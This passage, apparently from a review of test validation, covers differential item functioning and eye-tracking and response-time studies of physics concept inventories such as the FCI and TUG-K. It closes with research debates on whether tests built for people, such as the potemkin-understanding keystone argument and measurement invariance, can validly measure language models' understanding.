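P is again the probability of a correct answer, X is the student's total score, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the comparison group. β₀ is the intercept, and β₁ is the effect of the total score. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, the same group has an advantage at every score, which is uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform, meaning that the size of the advantage depends on the score and which group has it may change. The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss non-uniform DIF because opposite advantages at different scores cancel out.

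*Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017) shows why comparing total scores cannot replace either method. On a biology inventory, men averaged 12.7 points out of 20 and women 11.9, but no item had significant DIF. In a simulated data set, 1,000 men and 1,000 women had identical score distributions, but two items had DIF.

Traxler and colleagues applied the Mantel-Haenszel method to their 4,716 tests, 23% of them taken by women. Eight items had large DIF. In the table, a negative Δ means the item favoured men over women with the same total score.

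| Item | Situation | Men correct | Women correct | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Kicked hockey puck | 80% | 84% | +1.89 |
| 12 | Ball fired from a cannon | 93% | 80% | −1.97 |
| 14 | Bowling ball falling from an airliner | 67% | 40% | −1.97 |
| 15 | Car pushing a broken-down truck | 60% | 66% | +1.77 |
| 21 | Drifting rocket turns its engine on | 47% | 23% | −1.86 |
| 22 | Same rocket, engine still on | 58% | 34% | −1.61 |
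| 23 | Same rocket, engine turned off | 77% | 45% | −2.70 |
| 27 | Pushed box after the pushing stops | 77% | 53% | −1.87 |

On item 23, a man's odds of answering correctly were about three times those of a woman with the same total score. On item 14, 30% of the women and 10% of the men chose a path on which the ball falls backwards from the plane. On items 21 and 22, the most popular wrong answer would be right if the engine gave the rocket one short push, and Traxler and colleagues suspected that the word "thrust" suggested this to some students. They found no explanation that covers all eight items. Men might have seen more falling and flying objects in video games, but a similar argument about everyday experience should apply to the puck and truck items, where women had the advantage.

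An earlier study of 4,775 high-school students also found large DIF against women on item 23, and smaller DIF in the same direction as here on items 9, 14 and 15. When Traxler and colleagues removed the eight items, and two more that showed DIF once those were gone, the gap between men and women shrank from 8.0 to 4.3 percentage points. In two smaller samples from other universities the gap shrank less, from 12.9 to 11.4 points and from 13.5 to 12.7. The removed items explain about half the gap in the first sample and little of it in the other two.

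Matching students by total score is also circular, because the total includes the suspect items. Four items with small or moderate DIF no longer showed it after the researchers removed the worst items. If every item were equally unfair to women, the total would be unfair by the same amount, and the method would not detect the unfairness.

DIF does not prove that an item is unfair either. Martinková and colleagues describe an item about childhood illnesses in a Czech medical-school entrance exam. Women did better on it, probably because they spend more time with children, and the faculty kept it because doctors need to know about these illnesses. In Massachusetts, by contrast, five of six science items that experts had singled out showed DIF against children from poor families or children still learning English. Some of these children answered wrongly but showed in interviews that they understood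 the science, so the items were flawed.

### American and South African students

The same question arises when a test is used in different countries. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (Naylor, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 at the University of Johannesburg. Most or all of the students had not yet taken the course. The researchers matched students by skills rather than total score, using a model that classifies each student by which of three skills they have mastered: using vectors, relating concepts and reading diagrams. They then tested whether students with the same skills had the same chance of answering each item correctly in both groups. The chances differed on 28 of the 30 items, and the researchers labelled 14 items as having high differential item functioning (DIF).

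The number 14 deserves less weight than it seems to. The label depends mainly on Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√P₁) − 2 arcsin(√P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the success rates in the two countries, without matching for skill. A large h can therefore reflect a real difference in how much physics the students know. h also does not depend on the list of skills each item requires, so it could not have changed when Naylor and colleagues changed that list. They report that the labels stayed the same and treat this as a sign that the differences are genuine.

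The direction of the gaps is better evidence. Americans did much better on item 24 (63% against 8%), while South Africans did much better on item 17, about the forces on a lift (56% against 14%). Of the 14 items, 11 favoured the Americans and three favoured the South Africans. If one group simply knew more physics, there would not be such large gaps in both directions.

Two of the American figures are odd, however. Only 7% of the American students answered item 9 correctly, and only 6% answered item 19 correctly. In Traxler and colleagues' pretests of more than 5,000 American students, neither item fell below 20%. A mistake in scoring or numbering the items would also produce large gaps in both directions, and researchers should rule it out before attributing the results to culture. For now, the study is a good reason not to assume that the FCI works the same way in both countries, but it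 is weak evidence about how students in either country reason.

### Different reasoning, same answers

Item 16 of the FCI, in which a car pushes a truck at constant speed, has good statistics in the American data, except that it is easy. More than 90% of both men and women answered it correctly, its discrimination a was 1.51 for men and 2.15 for women, and its DIF was negligible. But it is one of the three items with high false-positive rates in Japan. The American students may have reasoned better, but these statistics cannot show whether they did.

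This limit applies to every method above, because they all start from the same table of answers. If two response processes lead to the same choices, their rows in the table are identical, and so is any result calculated from them. A student who works out all 30 answers from Newton's laws and a language model that has memorised the key would both score 100% and choose the same option on every item. More students would make the estimates more precise without changing this. DIF analysis, which researchers have also used to compare people with chatbots, can detect a difference in reasoning only when it changes how often test-takers of equal ability answer correctly.

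## Eye movements and response times

A record of how students answered can sometimes distinguish students who chose the same option for different reasons. Besides spoken reasoning, researchers have mainly recorded where students look during a concept inventory and how long they take to answer.

### How eye tracking works

An eye tracker uses a camera, usually attached to a computer screen, to estimate many times a second which point on the screen a person is looking at. The gaze rests on one spot, typically for 0.1 to 0.6 seconds (a fixation), and then jumps to another (a saccade). Software tells the two apart by speed. When Klein and colleagues tracked students taking the TUG-K, the inventory about motion graphs, their software counted a movement as a saccade if the eyes were turning faster than 30 degrees per second and accelerating sharply.

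The manufacturer put the tracker's error at less than 0.4 degrees, which is about 4 millimetres on the screen for a student sitting 62 centimetres away. An error of this size hardly matters for identifying which answer option a student is looking at, but it does matter for distinguishing neighbouring marks on a graph's axis.

Researchers then divide the picture on the screen into areas of interest. For a multiple-choice item, they might draw one box around the question and one around each option. They can then calculate:

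- the visit duration, or dwell time, which is the total time the gaze spends in an area
- the number of fixations in an area
- the number of transitions, which are moves of the gaze from one area to another.

Inferring what people are thinking from their gaze requires a further assumption. The usual one is the eye-mind assumption that people are attending to whatever they are fixating on, which comes from Just and Carpenter's research on reading. It is plausible for someone reading a sentence, but a physics student can stare at a graph while trying to remember a formula. Hahn and Klein (2022), in *Eye tracking in physics education research*, reviewed 33 journal articles published between 2005 and 2021. Only 14 gave any theoretical basis for interpreting gaze, and 13 of those relied on the eye-mind assumption.

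One of the reviewed experiments shows how much eye-tracking results depend on which areas of a picture researchers choose to analyze. Kozhevnikov and colleagues showed 15 students a picture of a moving puck that receives a kick. Students with good spatial ability looked at the empty part of the picture where the puck would travel. If the researchers had drawn boxes only around the printed objects, they would have missed this pattern.

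### Time spent and correct answers

Klein and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 115 students as they answered all 26 items of the TUG-K, which produced about 40 hours of recordings and 500,000 fixations. The students had already finished the topic at school. They worked at their own pace, could not return to earlier items, and rated their confidence in each answer. On average they took 20 minutes and answered 59% of the items correctly.

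Fast and slow students did about equally well. The correlation between total time and score was −0.17, not statistically significant. With 115 students, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.34 and zero, so weaker students may take somewhat longer. Total time had a statistically significant correlation of −0.25 with average confidence. The two correlations are too close to show that time depends more on confidence than on accuracy.

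Answers to single items are better evidence of that. Klein and colleagues measured effects with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large. Students looked longer at the question (d = 0.20) and at the options (d = 0.34) when they were less confident, whether or not they were right. The time spent on each differed very little between correct and incorrect answers. The difference for the options was significant at the usual 5% threshold but not at the 0.1% threshold, which the researchers had set because they had about 3,000 answers.

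Total time was a poor guide to accuracy in other studies too. Hahn and Klein list the same result for questions on forces, statics and wave optics. In medicine, *Comparison of cognitive workload between very short answer questions and multiple-choice questions* reports a statistically significant but very weak correlation of −0.12 between accuracy and the number of fixations, for 34 students and 39 questions.

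### Which options students look at

Klein and colleagues had to look at each option separately to find a clear difference between right and wrong answers. For each item, they compared the time students spent on the correct option with the average time spent on a wrong one. The table gives these times in seconds for three items.

| Item | Students who answered | Correct option | Average wrong option |
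|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correctly | 5.76 | 3.55 |
| 1 | wrongly | 3.39 | 4.63 |
| 12 | correctly | 4.31 | 4.22 |
| 12 | wrongly | 4.23 | 3.21 |
| 21 | correctly | 8.27 | 2.63 |
| 21 | wrongly | 3.02 | 3.06 |

On items 1 and 21, students who answered wrongly spent less time on the correct option and more on the wrong ones than students who answered correctly. The same pattern was significant on 25 of the 26 items, and on 22 after a correction for running 26 tests.

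Item 12 was the exception, and items 13, 20 and 26 failed the stricter test. Items 12, 20 and 26 have options such as "graphs I, III and V", so students who pick a wrong option may still be looking at graphs that are part of the correct one. Nearly nine in ten students answered item 13 correctly, which left only about a dozen wrong answers to compare.

Klein and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.95 for all items together, and effects between 0.41 and 5.94 for the single items that showed one. The largest figures look too high. Applying the standard formula to their published test statistics gives a d of about 2 for item 21, rather than 5.94, and 0.86 for the whole test, rather than 0.95. The analysis of the whole test also treats each student's 26 answers as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But the effect is very probably real, because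 it is large on most items when they are analysed separately.

The effect's meaning is less clear, because people may look longer at an option simply because they are choosing it. Klein and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Tsai and colleagues, *Visual attention for solving multiple-choice science problem*. Six students worked on a single item and generally paid more attention to the options they chose than to those they rejected.

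A rough calculation shows how much of the TUG-K result this could explain. Suppose every student spends c seconds on the option they choose and u seconds on each of the other four, whatever they know about physics. Students who answer correctly then spend c on the correct option and u on each wrong one. Students who answer wrongly spend u on the correct option and an average of (c + 3u)/4 on the wrong ones, since they chose one of the four.

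For item 1, the students who answered correctly had c = 5.76 and u = 3.55. The calculation predicts that students who answered wrongly would spend 3.55 seconds on the correct option and 4.10 on the average wrong one. The measured times were 3.39 and 4.63. For item 24, the predictions are 3.21 and 3.71 seconds, and the measured times were 2.91 and 3.67. The fit is worse on some other items, including 10 and 21. Still, much of the effect could arise if gaze only followed the choice, which the researchers already knew from the answers.

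Attention to options that students do not choose is more informative. Klein and colleagues sorted the options into four classes, using the answers of about 500 students who had taken the revised test in an earlier study:

- correct options
- the most popular wrong option on each item
- other popular wrong options, which more than 10% of students had chosen
- unpopular wrong options.

Students at every level looked least at the unpopular options. Those who scored above 80% looked more at the correct options and less at all the others than weaker students did, but they still looked more at the most popular distractors than at the other wrong options. The differences between the classes were modest, with d between 0.14 and 0.46. Klein and colleagues see this as evidence that the distractors reflect flawed ideas that students have to deal with while solving the problem.

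It is evidence of that, but not strong evidence. A student who scores 80% has still chosen a wrong option on about five items, so some of the extra attention to popular distractors again comes from choosing them. The classes also fit these students imperfectly, since their most popular wrong answer differed from the earlier study's on seven of the 22 items with ordinary options.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Eye-tracking of visual attention in web-based assessment using the Force Concept Inventory*, found something similar on the FCI. They randomly assigned 89 university students to take the test either before or after seven weeks of teaching. Students tested before the teaching looked mainly at options that match common misconceptions and ignored the correct ones. Those tested afterwards scored higher and looked mainly at the correct options, but still paid a lot of attention to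 the misconceptions. According to Klein and colleagues, this last finding came from a closer analysis of three items on Newton's third law.

Han and colleagues concluded that old and new ideas were competing in the students' minds. That may be right, but a student who has completely given up a misconception still has to read the option that expresses it, and may need longer to reject a tempting option than an absurd one. It would help to know how long physics professors look at the same options. The two groups also contained different students, so the study does not show how any one student's attention changed.

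### Using gaze to check the items

A developer might want to know something simpler, such as whether students use the parts of an item as intended. Klein, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Test of understanding graphs in kinematics*, counted transitions in the recordings of the same 115 students. They then used cluster analysis to group the 26 items by similarity in these counts alone, and found three groups.

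| Items in the group | What the student has to do | Transitions between question and options | Transitions between options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Choose a graph that fits a text | 6.3 | 17.5 |
| 4 | Choose a graph that fits another graph | 22.1 | 14.2 |
| 15 | Choose a text or number that fits a graph | 11.0 | 6.6 |

These numbers make sense, because students compare the options with each other when the options are graphs, and keep going back to the question when it contains a graph as well. If students had rarely looked back at the question's graph on the four items in the middle row, the developers would have had reason to suspect that students could answer those items without it.

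The result shows little about physics, however, because the groups correspond to the visible layout of the items and were almost the same for correct and incorrect answers. The TUG-K has seven objectives, and the transitions did not separate all of them. Items on the slope of a graph were in the same group as items on the area under it, although the area items were among the hardest on the test. Transitions also varied more with students' confidence than with their accuracy. In the top row, for example, unsure students moved between question and options 29% more often than confident ones.

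### How consistent the findings are

Eye tracking in physics education is still a small but growing field. Of the 33 articles that Hahn and Klein reviewed, 27 had appeared since 2014. Most concerned mechanics, and 28 recorded students while they solved problems or took tests. The average sample was 54 people, and the largest was 119. Seven studies lost participants for technical reasons, about 16% on average. Only three articles covered a complete concept inventory: the study by Han and colleagues and the two on the TUG-K, which used the same students.

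The most consistent finding is that total viewing time is unrelated to accuracy. In studies of kinematics graphs, forces, motion maps and wave optics, students who answered correctly looked longer at the correct option. A study of 20 students working on statics questions did not find this; students who were right looked less at the questions and diagrams, apparently because they could pick out the key information faster. Results on transitions during tests and on the average length of a fixation are mixed.

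Even studies that used the same questions have had different results. Susac and colleagues gave questions about line graphs to physics and psychology students. The physics students did better and looked at the graphs for longer. Klein and colleagues repeated the study with physics and economics students. The physics students again did better, but both groups looked at the graphs for about the same time. In the original study, the psychology students spent little time on problems they could not solve, so perhaps they gave up sooner. Economics students may also have more practice with graphs. Either way, a researcher could not have used viewing time to tell which group understood the graphs better.

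Experts may look at the relevant part of a diagram for longer because they know it matters, or for less time because they understand it faster. Hahn and Klein found both explanations in the literature. If either result can count as a sign of expertise, looking time is a weak test of it unless the researchers say in advance which result they expect.

Two groups of researchers avoided some of these difficulties. Madsen and colleagues first used interviews to find out which parts of a diagram students rely on when they reason correctly or incorrectly. They then tracked the eye movements of 24 other people and found that those who answered wrongly spent a larger share of their time looking at the parts associated with wrong reasoning. This result cannot be explained by people looking at the answer they are about to choose, because the areas were in the diagram and the researchers had chosen them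 beforehand.

Rouinfar and colleagues gave some of their 80 students visual cues that drew attention to the relevant part of a diagram, and these students were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a correct one. This suggests that attention can affect the answer as well as follow from it. On a later problem without cues, though, the students who had switched spent less time looking at the relevant areas. The researchers took this as a sign that the skill was becoming automatic. That is possible, but it means that longer and shorter looks have both counted as progress in this field.

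About two-thirds of the reviewed studies collected additional data, most often students' explanations of their thinking, confidence ratings or measures of spatial ability. Explanations are difficult to combine with eye tracking because talking may change where people look. Ibrahim and Ding had 22 students solve each problem silently and then again while thinking aloud. This kept talking from affecting the first recording, but the students had already seen the problem by the second round, so their explanations may not describe what they did the first time.

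### Testing a rival interpretation

Yaneva, Clauser and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data*, used eye tracking to look for evidence against the intended interpretation of a test's scores. They worked for the National Board of Medical Examiners, an American organisation that writes exams for doctors, and studied questions from one of its self-assessments. Each question describes a patient and asks, for example, for the most likely diagnosis. A high score is meant to reflect clinical reasoning, in which a doctor gathers information about a patient, forms a hypothesis and checks it against what they know.

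The rival interpretation is that people get the answers right by working backwards from the options. In the researchers' algebra example, a student asked for the value of x can solve the equation or try each of the five options until one fits. If most correct answers came from trying the options, the score would not be a good measure of algebra. In the medical test, people who work backwards should look at the options early, then look back and forth many times between the options and the description of the patient.

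Twenty-six final-year medical students each answered 38 questions, and 732 of the 988 answers were correct. The researchers calculated 119 features for each answer, nearly all from the student's eye movements, such as when the student first looked at the options and how often they returned to them. They trained a statistical model on 80% of the answers to predict whether an answer was correct, and tested it on the rest. They did not decide beforehand which features should matter, which reduced the risk of noticing only the patterns they expected.

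In the model, students who answered correctly tended to look at the options later and return to them less often than those who answered incorrectly, which is the opposite of what the rival interpretation predicts. This counts in favour of the test, because if the successful students had gone straight to the options, it would have cast doubt on the claim that the questions measure clinical reasoning.

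The predictions were not very good. The researchers' main measure was precision, the share of predictions that turn out to be right, averaged over predictions of correct and incorrect answers and weighted by how common each kind of answer was. Precision was 0.56 for a rule that always predicts a correct answer and 0.64 for a model that used only the response time, the number of options and which student was answering. It rose to 0.75 with the gaze features and to 0.79 with the nine most useful features. But the models with gaze features were right only 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the rule, a difference of about four answers on a test set of about 200.

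The comparison also doesn't rule out the possibility that the length of the patient descriptions explains the result, because the simpler models included nothing about the questions except the number of options. Students take longer to read a longer description, so they get to the options later, whatever their approach. If the questions with longer descriptions happened to be easier, the timing of the first look at the options would predict correct answers for that reason alone.

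Yaneva and colleagues argue that process data can refute an interpretation more easily than confirm it. They quote a 1950 study of pilots' eye movements, which concluded that if we know where a pilot is looking, "we know something of what he is thinking about". They also warn against teaching students to read the description first to raise their scores. Students who know the disease may read in an orderly way because they recognise it, and if so, copying their reading order would not help students who don't.

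### Response times

Response times are much easier to collect, since any computer-based test can record them. Lasry, Watkins and colleagues (2013), in *Response Times to Conceptual Questions*, timed students on individual FCI questions before and after teaching. Wrong answers took longer than correct ones, both kinds took longer after the course, and students took longer when they were less confident. The researchers concluded that students do not choose distractors automatically. At the least, most of the wrong answers were probably not quick guesses.

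The opposite pattern also occurs. Heckler, Scaife and Sayre (2010), in *Response Times and Misconception-like Responses to Science Questions*, showed students a curve with two marked points and asked, for example, at which point a car was moving faster. The correct answer is the point where the curve is steeper, but many students choose the higher point. Scores on the hard questions, where the steeper point was the lower one, depended on what the graph was about:

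| Type of graph | Students | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 77 | 94% |
| Position of a car against time | 94 | 72% |
| Electric potential against position | 38 | 47% |

On the two physics graphs, wrong answers were faster than correct ones, typically by about half a second. The wrong answers were not random guesses. On the electric graphs, over 95% of them were the higher point, and most students got either all the questions right or all of them wrong.

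In a second experiment, the researchers asked 18 students directly which point was higher or which was steeper. The students were almost always right on both tasks but took 0.8 seconds to compare heights and 1.2 seconds to compare slopes. This suggested that some students choose the wrong answer because it comes to mind first. The researchers tested this by making 37 students wait three seconds before answering the electric questions. These students averaged 70%, while 35 students who could answer at once averaged 49%.

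This result is important for concept inventories because a student who picks the distractor may be able to work out the correct answer. However, the screen told students during the delay to consider their answer carefully, so the improvement may have come from this advice rather than the extra time. The sample was also small, and the improvement was only just significant (p = 0.04).

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An FCI question takes some time to read, and an unsure student may go back and forth between the options. Heckler and colleagues used questions that most students answered in two or three seconds, and for which a wrong method is quicker than the right one.

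Findings on how teaching affects response times also differ. Lasry and colleagues measured longer response times on the FCI after a course, while Han and colleagues found no change in total time. Bonham's *Latent Response Times and Cognitive Processing on the FMCE* examined another mechanics test, the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, and found that students who used Newtonian ideas became faster, while those who used the main misconception did not. Bonham also found that students generally read the question but did not systematically read all the options.

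A response time by itself is therefore weak evidence of understanding, but it is more useful for catching specific problems with a test. Someone who answers a long question in one second cannot have read it. If many people start answering at random near the end, the test is too long for the time allowed, and the score partly measures speed.

### Whether validation needs eye tracking

Eye tracking supplements other evidence in test validation but is not routinely required. Teachers and researchers used the FCI and the TUG-K for more than twenty years before anyone recorded students' eye movements throughout either test, and most of the evidence for both still comes from interviews and answer statistics. PhysPort lists more than 90 research-based assessments, and hardly any of their developers have studied how students look at the items.

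In *Using Eye-Tracking Data to Examine Response Processes in Digital Competence Assessment*, Bartolomé, Garaizar and colleagues (2025) used eye tracking to check how people worked through a test of digital skills. They note that the method is expensive and hard to organise on a large scale, and regard it as a complement to other evidence. Samples are growing, and Akbas, Cihat Corbaci and Kahraman (2026) tracked 159 people on a ten-item reading test, but that is still far short of the thousands of answers available for a study of item statistics.

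Developers of a new inventory would usually learn more from think-aloud interviews than from spending the same time on eye tracking, because a student can say that they chose the right option for the wrong reason, and a fixation cannot show this. Eye tracking is worth the effort when the claim is about something people do with their eyes and may not notice or remember, such as whether they read a diagram before answering. If an AI benchmark's score is supposed to show understanding, the benchmark is weaker without evidence of how its items are answered, but that evidence doesn't have to come from eye tracking.

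## Arguments about whether a test made for people can measure an AI system

Researchers have used interviews, answer statistics and eye movements to learn much about how students answer concept inventories. That evidence would apply more easily to language models if they misunderstood concepts in the same ways people do.

### The keystone argument

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why exams work for people. In principle, people could misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but they do so in only a few, and their mistakes are predictable. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short exam can therefore rule out all the likely misunderstandings.

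To state this formally, let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, f*, is correct. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, and Fₗ is the set that language models can have. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings such that:

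if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a keystone as a minimal set of strings that a person can label correctly only if they understand the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it labels a whole keystone correctly but interprets the concept incorrectly. The term comes from Potemkin villages, façades meant to look like real settlements. The paper's main result is that keystones are a valid test for language models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations of a concept.

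Suppose, for example, that people misunderstand Newton's third law in only three ways. They think the greater force is exerted by the heavier object, by the faster one, or by the one with an engine or muscles. Suppose also that a language model treats the forces as equal except when the masses are given in pounds. Each row of the table describes a situation where two objects exert equal forces on each other. A 1 means that someone with the interpretation at the top of the column would accept that the forces are equal, and a 0 means that they would not.

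| Situation | Correct | Heavier | Faster | Engine or muscles | Pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A truck and a lighter car collide at equal speeds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. A rolling ball hits an identical ball at rest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. A person pushes a crate of the same mass, and neither moves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Two identical ten-pound balls collide at equal speeds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

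Situations 1 to 3 form a keystone because a person who gets all three right has none of the three misunderstandings, and removing any one of them would leave a misunderstanding undetected. The model also gets all three right but fails situation 4, the only item here that distinguishes it from such a person. The developer of a concept inventory would probably drop situation 4 as too easy, because every person gets it right, whatever they believe about forces.

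The condition Fₗ = Fₕ is sufficient but stricter than necessary. If the model's strange rule had been about trucks, the model would have failed situation 1, and the keystone would have worked even though no person has that rule. A test is safe as long as every wrong interpretation a model might have leads to a wrong answer on at least one item. Developers could in principle do this by finding out how models go wrong and adding items like situation 4, just as they build distractors from students' mistakes. But they have no established list of models' misunderstandings, and any such list might change with every new model.

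*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that these models have the same misunderstandings as people. Post-training is the stage that turns a system trained to predict text into a usable assistant. However, a model could be less human-like in general and still share people's misunderstandings of a particular concept.

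The argument also makes people look more orderly than they are. False positives on the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) show that students, too, can answer correctly without understanding. f has to agree with f* on every string, so a single slip counts as a misunderstanding, and by that standard hardly anybody understands Newton's third law. Exams for people work because they catch most of the common misunderstandings, which is less than the definition guarantees.

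### Whether a correct definition is enough

Mancoridis and colleagues then looked for potemkin understanding in seven models. They used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. Each model defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. They also gave the models three kinds of task that required using the concepts, and calculated how often a model failed when it had defined the concept correctly.

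| Task | Responses collected | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 2,030 | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate an example that meets certain constraints | 224 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 791 | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. The models were in fact wrong less often on this task than on the others. (In the conference proceedings, Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall rate for this task as 0.44, but the seven models' rates printed above it average 0.55.)

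In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft" as a rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions they cannot apply. The history of concept inventories supports this objection, since the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) was written because physics students did the same. A physics teacher would not accept a correct definition as sufficient evidence that a student understands a concept.

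Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and its performance on other questions improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model also answered ten more questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

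The LessWrong post also criticises the lack of a human comparison group. This gap is serious because some tasks required more than understanding the concept. For Pareto optimality, a model might have to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. A person who understands the concept could easily make a mistake on that task. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude-3.5 failed 22% of them. Some of the labels are also debatable. For the psychological biases, a model was marked wrong if it disagreed with the majority of three psychologists about whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias.

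The post mistakenly assumes that the researchers doubled all three rates, when they doubled only the first. It therefore halves all three, which gives error rates of about 20% for generating and editing. Its author still considers the results some evidence that models generalise badly, and doubts that people's error rates would be as high as even the halved ones.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models agree with themselves. Each model produced examples and non-examples of a concept, and later had to say which were which. GPT-4o disagreed with its earlier answer about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. In a second test, models answered a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, then wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. About 33% of o3-mini's grades differed from what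 the researchers expected, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's. The two tests can't both be good measures of the same kind of understanding if they rank these models in opposite orders.

Even without a human comparison, the experiment shows that, for these seven models, a correct definition was poor evidence that the model could reliably use the concept. It doesn't show that a good concept inventory would fail in the same way, since most of its items ask people to apply ideas to situations.

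All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the same gap between explaining and doing to the architecture of language models. If that is right, the gap should persist in newer models with the same architecture, but only new measurements can show how large it is now.

The closest recent evidence concerns judging definitions rather than applying them. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping some words. They gave both versions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Most models rejected the false definitions but also many true ones, although the researchers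 had expected them to recognise the true definitions and miss the subtle errors. Claude Opus 4.6 instead tended to accept false definitions even after identifying a problem.

This is a reason to test knowledge of a definition in more than one way, but it is weaker evidence that the models misunderstand the terms. The published prompt has a slot for the definition but no separate slot for the term, and suspicion is reasonable if a model cannot tell which term it is judging.

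### Three accounts of validity

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts, drawn from the theory of psychological testing, of what must be true before a score can count as a measure of understanding. Each account requires different evidence for the claim that a language model with an FCI score of 90% understands force.

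| Account | What validity requires | Evidence for the claim about force |
|---|---|---|
| Network of relations (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) | Scores are related to other measurements as a theory predicts | Across many models, FCI scores rise with scores on other force tests and are unrelated to scores on tests of unrelated abilities |
| Inferences (Messick, 1989; Kane) | Evidence supports each step from the answers to the interpretation and use of the score | Fair scoring, similar results on new items, success on force problems outside the test, and evidence for the planned use |
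| Causes (Borsboom, 2004) | The attribute exists, and differences in it cause differences in scores | Something inside the model amounts to an understanding of force, and changing it changes the answers |

Freiesleben prefers the first account for research on what language models can do. The causal account requires the attribute to exist inside the model, but researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular place or addition. The inferential account avoids this problem but offers little help in deciding what a word like "reasoning" means. Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

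On the network account, researchers should draw the network before they write any items. For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which treats reasoning as a broad ability made up of narrower tasks, such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism. People who reason well also tend to have a good working memory. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then check that models' reasoning scores rise with their working memory scores and are unrelated to emotional intelligence, which the example treats as independent of reasoning.

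Models might score very high on reasoning and low on working memory, which would not fit the human network. Then either a benchmark is bad or the network does not apply to models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate benchmarks carefully. That is sensible for now, but researchers might never find the human theory wrong about models unless they say beforehand what result would make them revise it.

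Positive correlations are also easy to get, because larger models with more training tend to do better at almost everything, a pattern that later studies examine across many benchmarks. A prediction that two scores will not correlate is a harder test. But even a network whose predictions all hold cannot rule out memorisation, which matters for certification. A model that had memorised the answers to every test in the network would score high on all of them, and if models differed mainly in how much they had memorised, their scores would rise and fall together as the theory predicts. Borsboom's demand to know what causes the answers addresses this problem.

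The inferential account is the most useful of the three for certification because only it includes the decision. The other two still supply evidence for its steps. The network can show that a score is related to other abilities, and causal evidence can show that correct answers do not come from memory. Freiesleben also expects the network account to need ideas from the inferential tradition once the legal and ethical consequences of scores matter.

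### Whether AI needs its own tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number but nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot is dead.

Critics of using human tests on AI systems point out that developers of psychological tests choose items and interpret scores using answers from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model does not belong to that population, so its answers to the same items may relate differently to whatever the test measures. The construct itself may not apply to a model either. Personality, for instance, is partly a matter of how people feel, and it is unclear what feeling would mean for a model.

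Sühr and colleagues therefore want evidence of measurement invariance:

P(answers | level of the trait, group) = P(answers | level of the trait)

Measurement invariance requires that people and models with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer. An item that violates this condition shows differential item functioning. Similar average scores do not establish invariance. Suppose that a personality test asks people to rate "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" from 1 to 5, and reverses the second rating when it calculates extraversion. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the first item and 2 on the second, for an average of 3. Human averages on one such test range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks like a normal person's even though its answers did not depend on what the items said.

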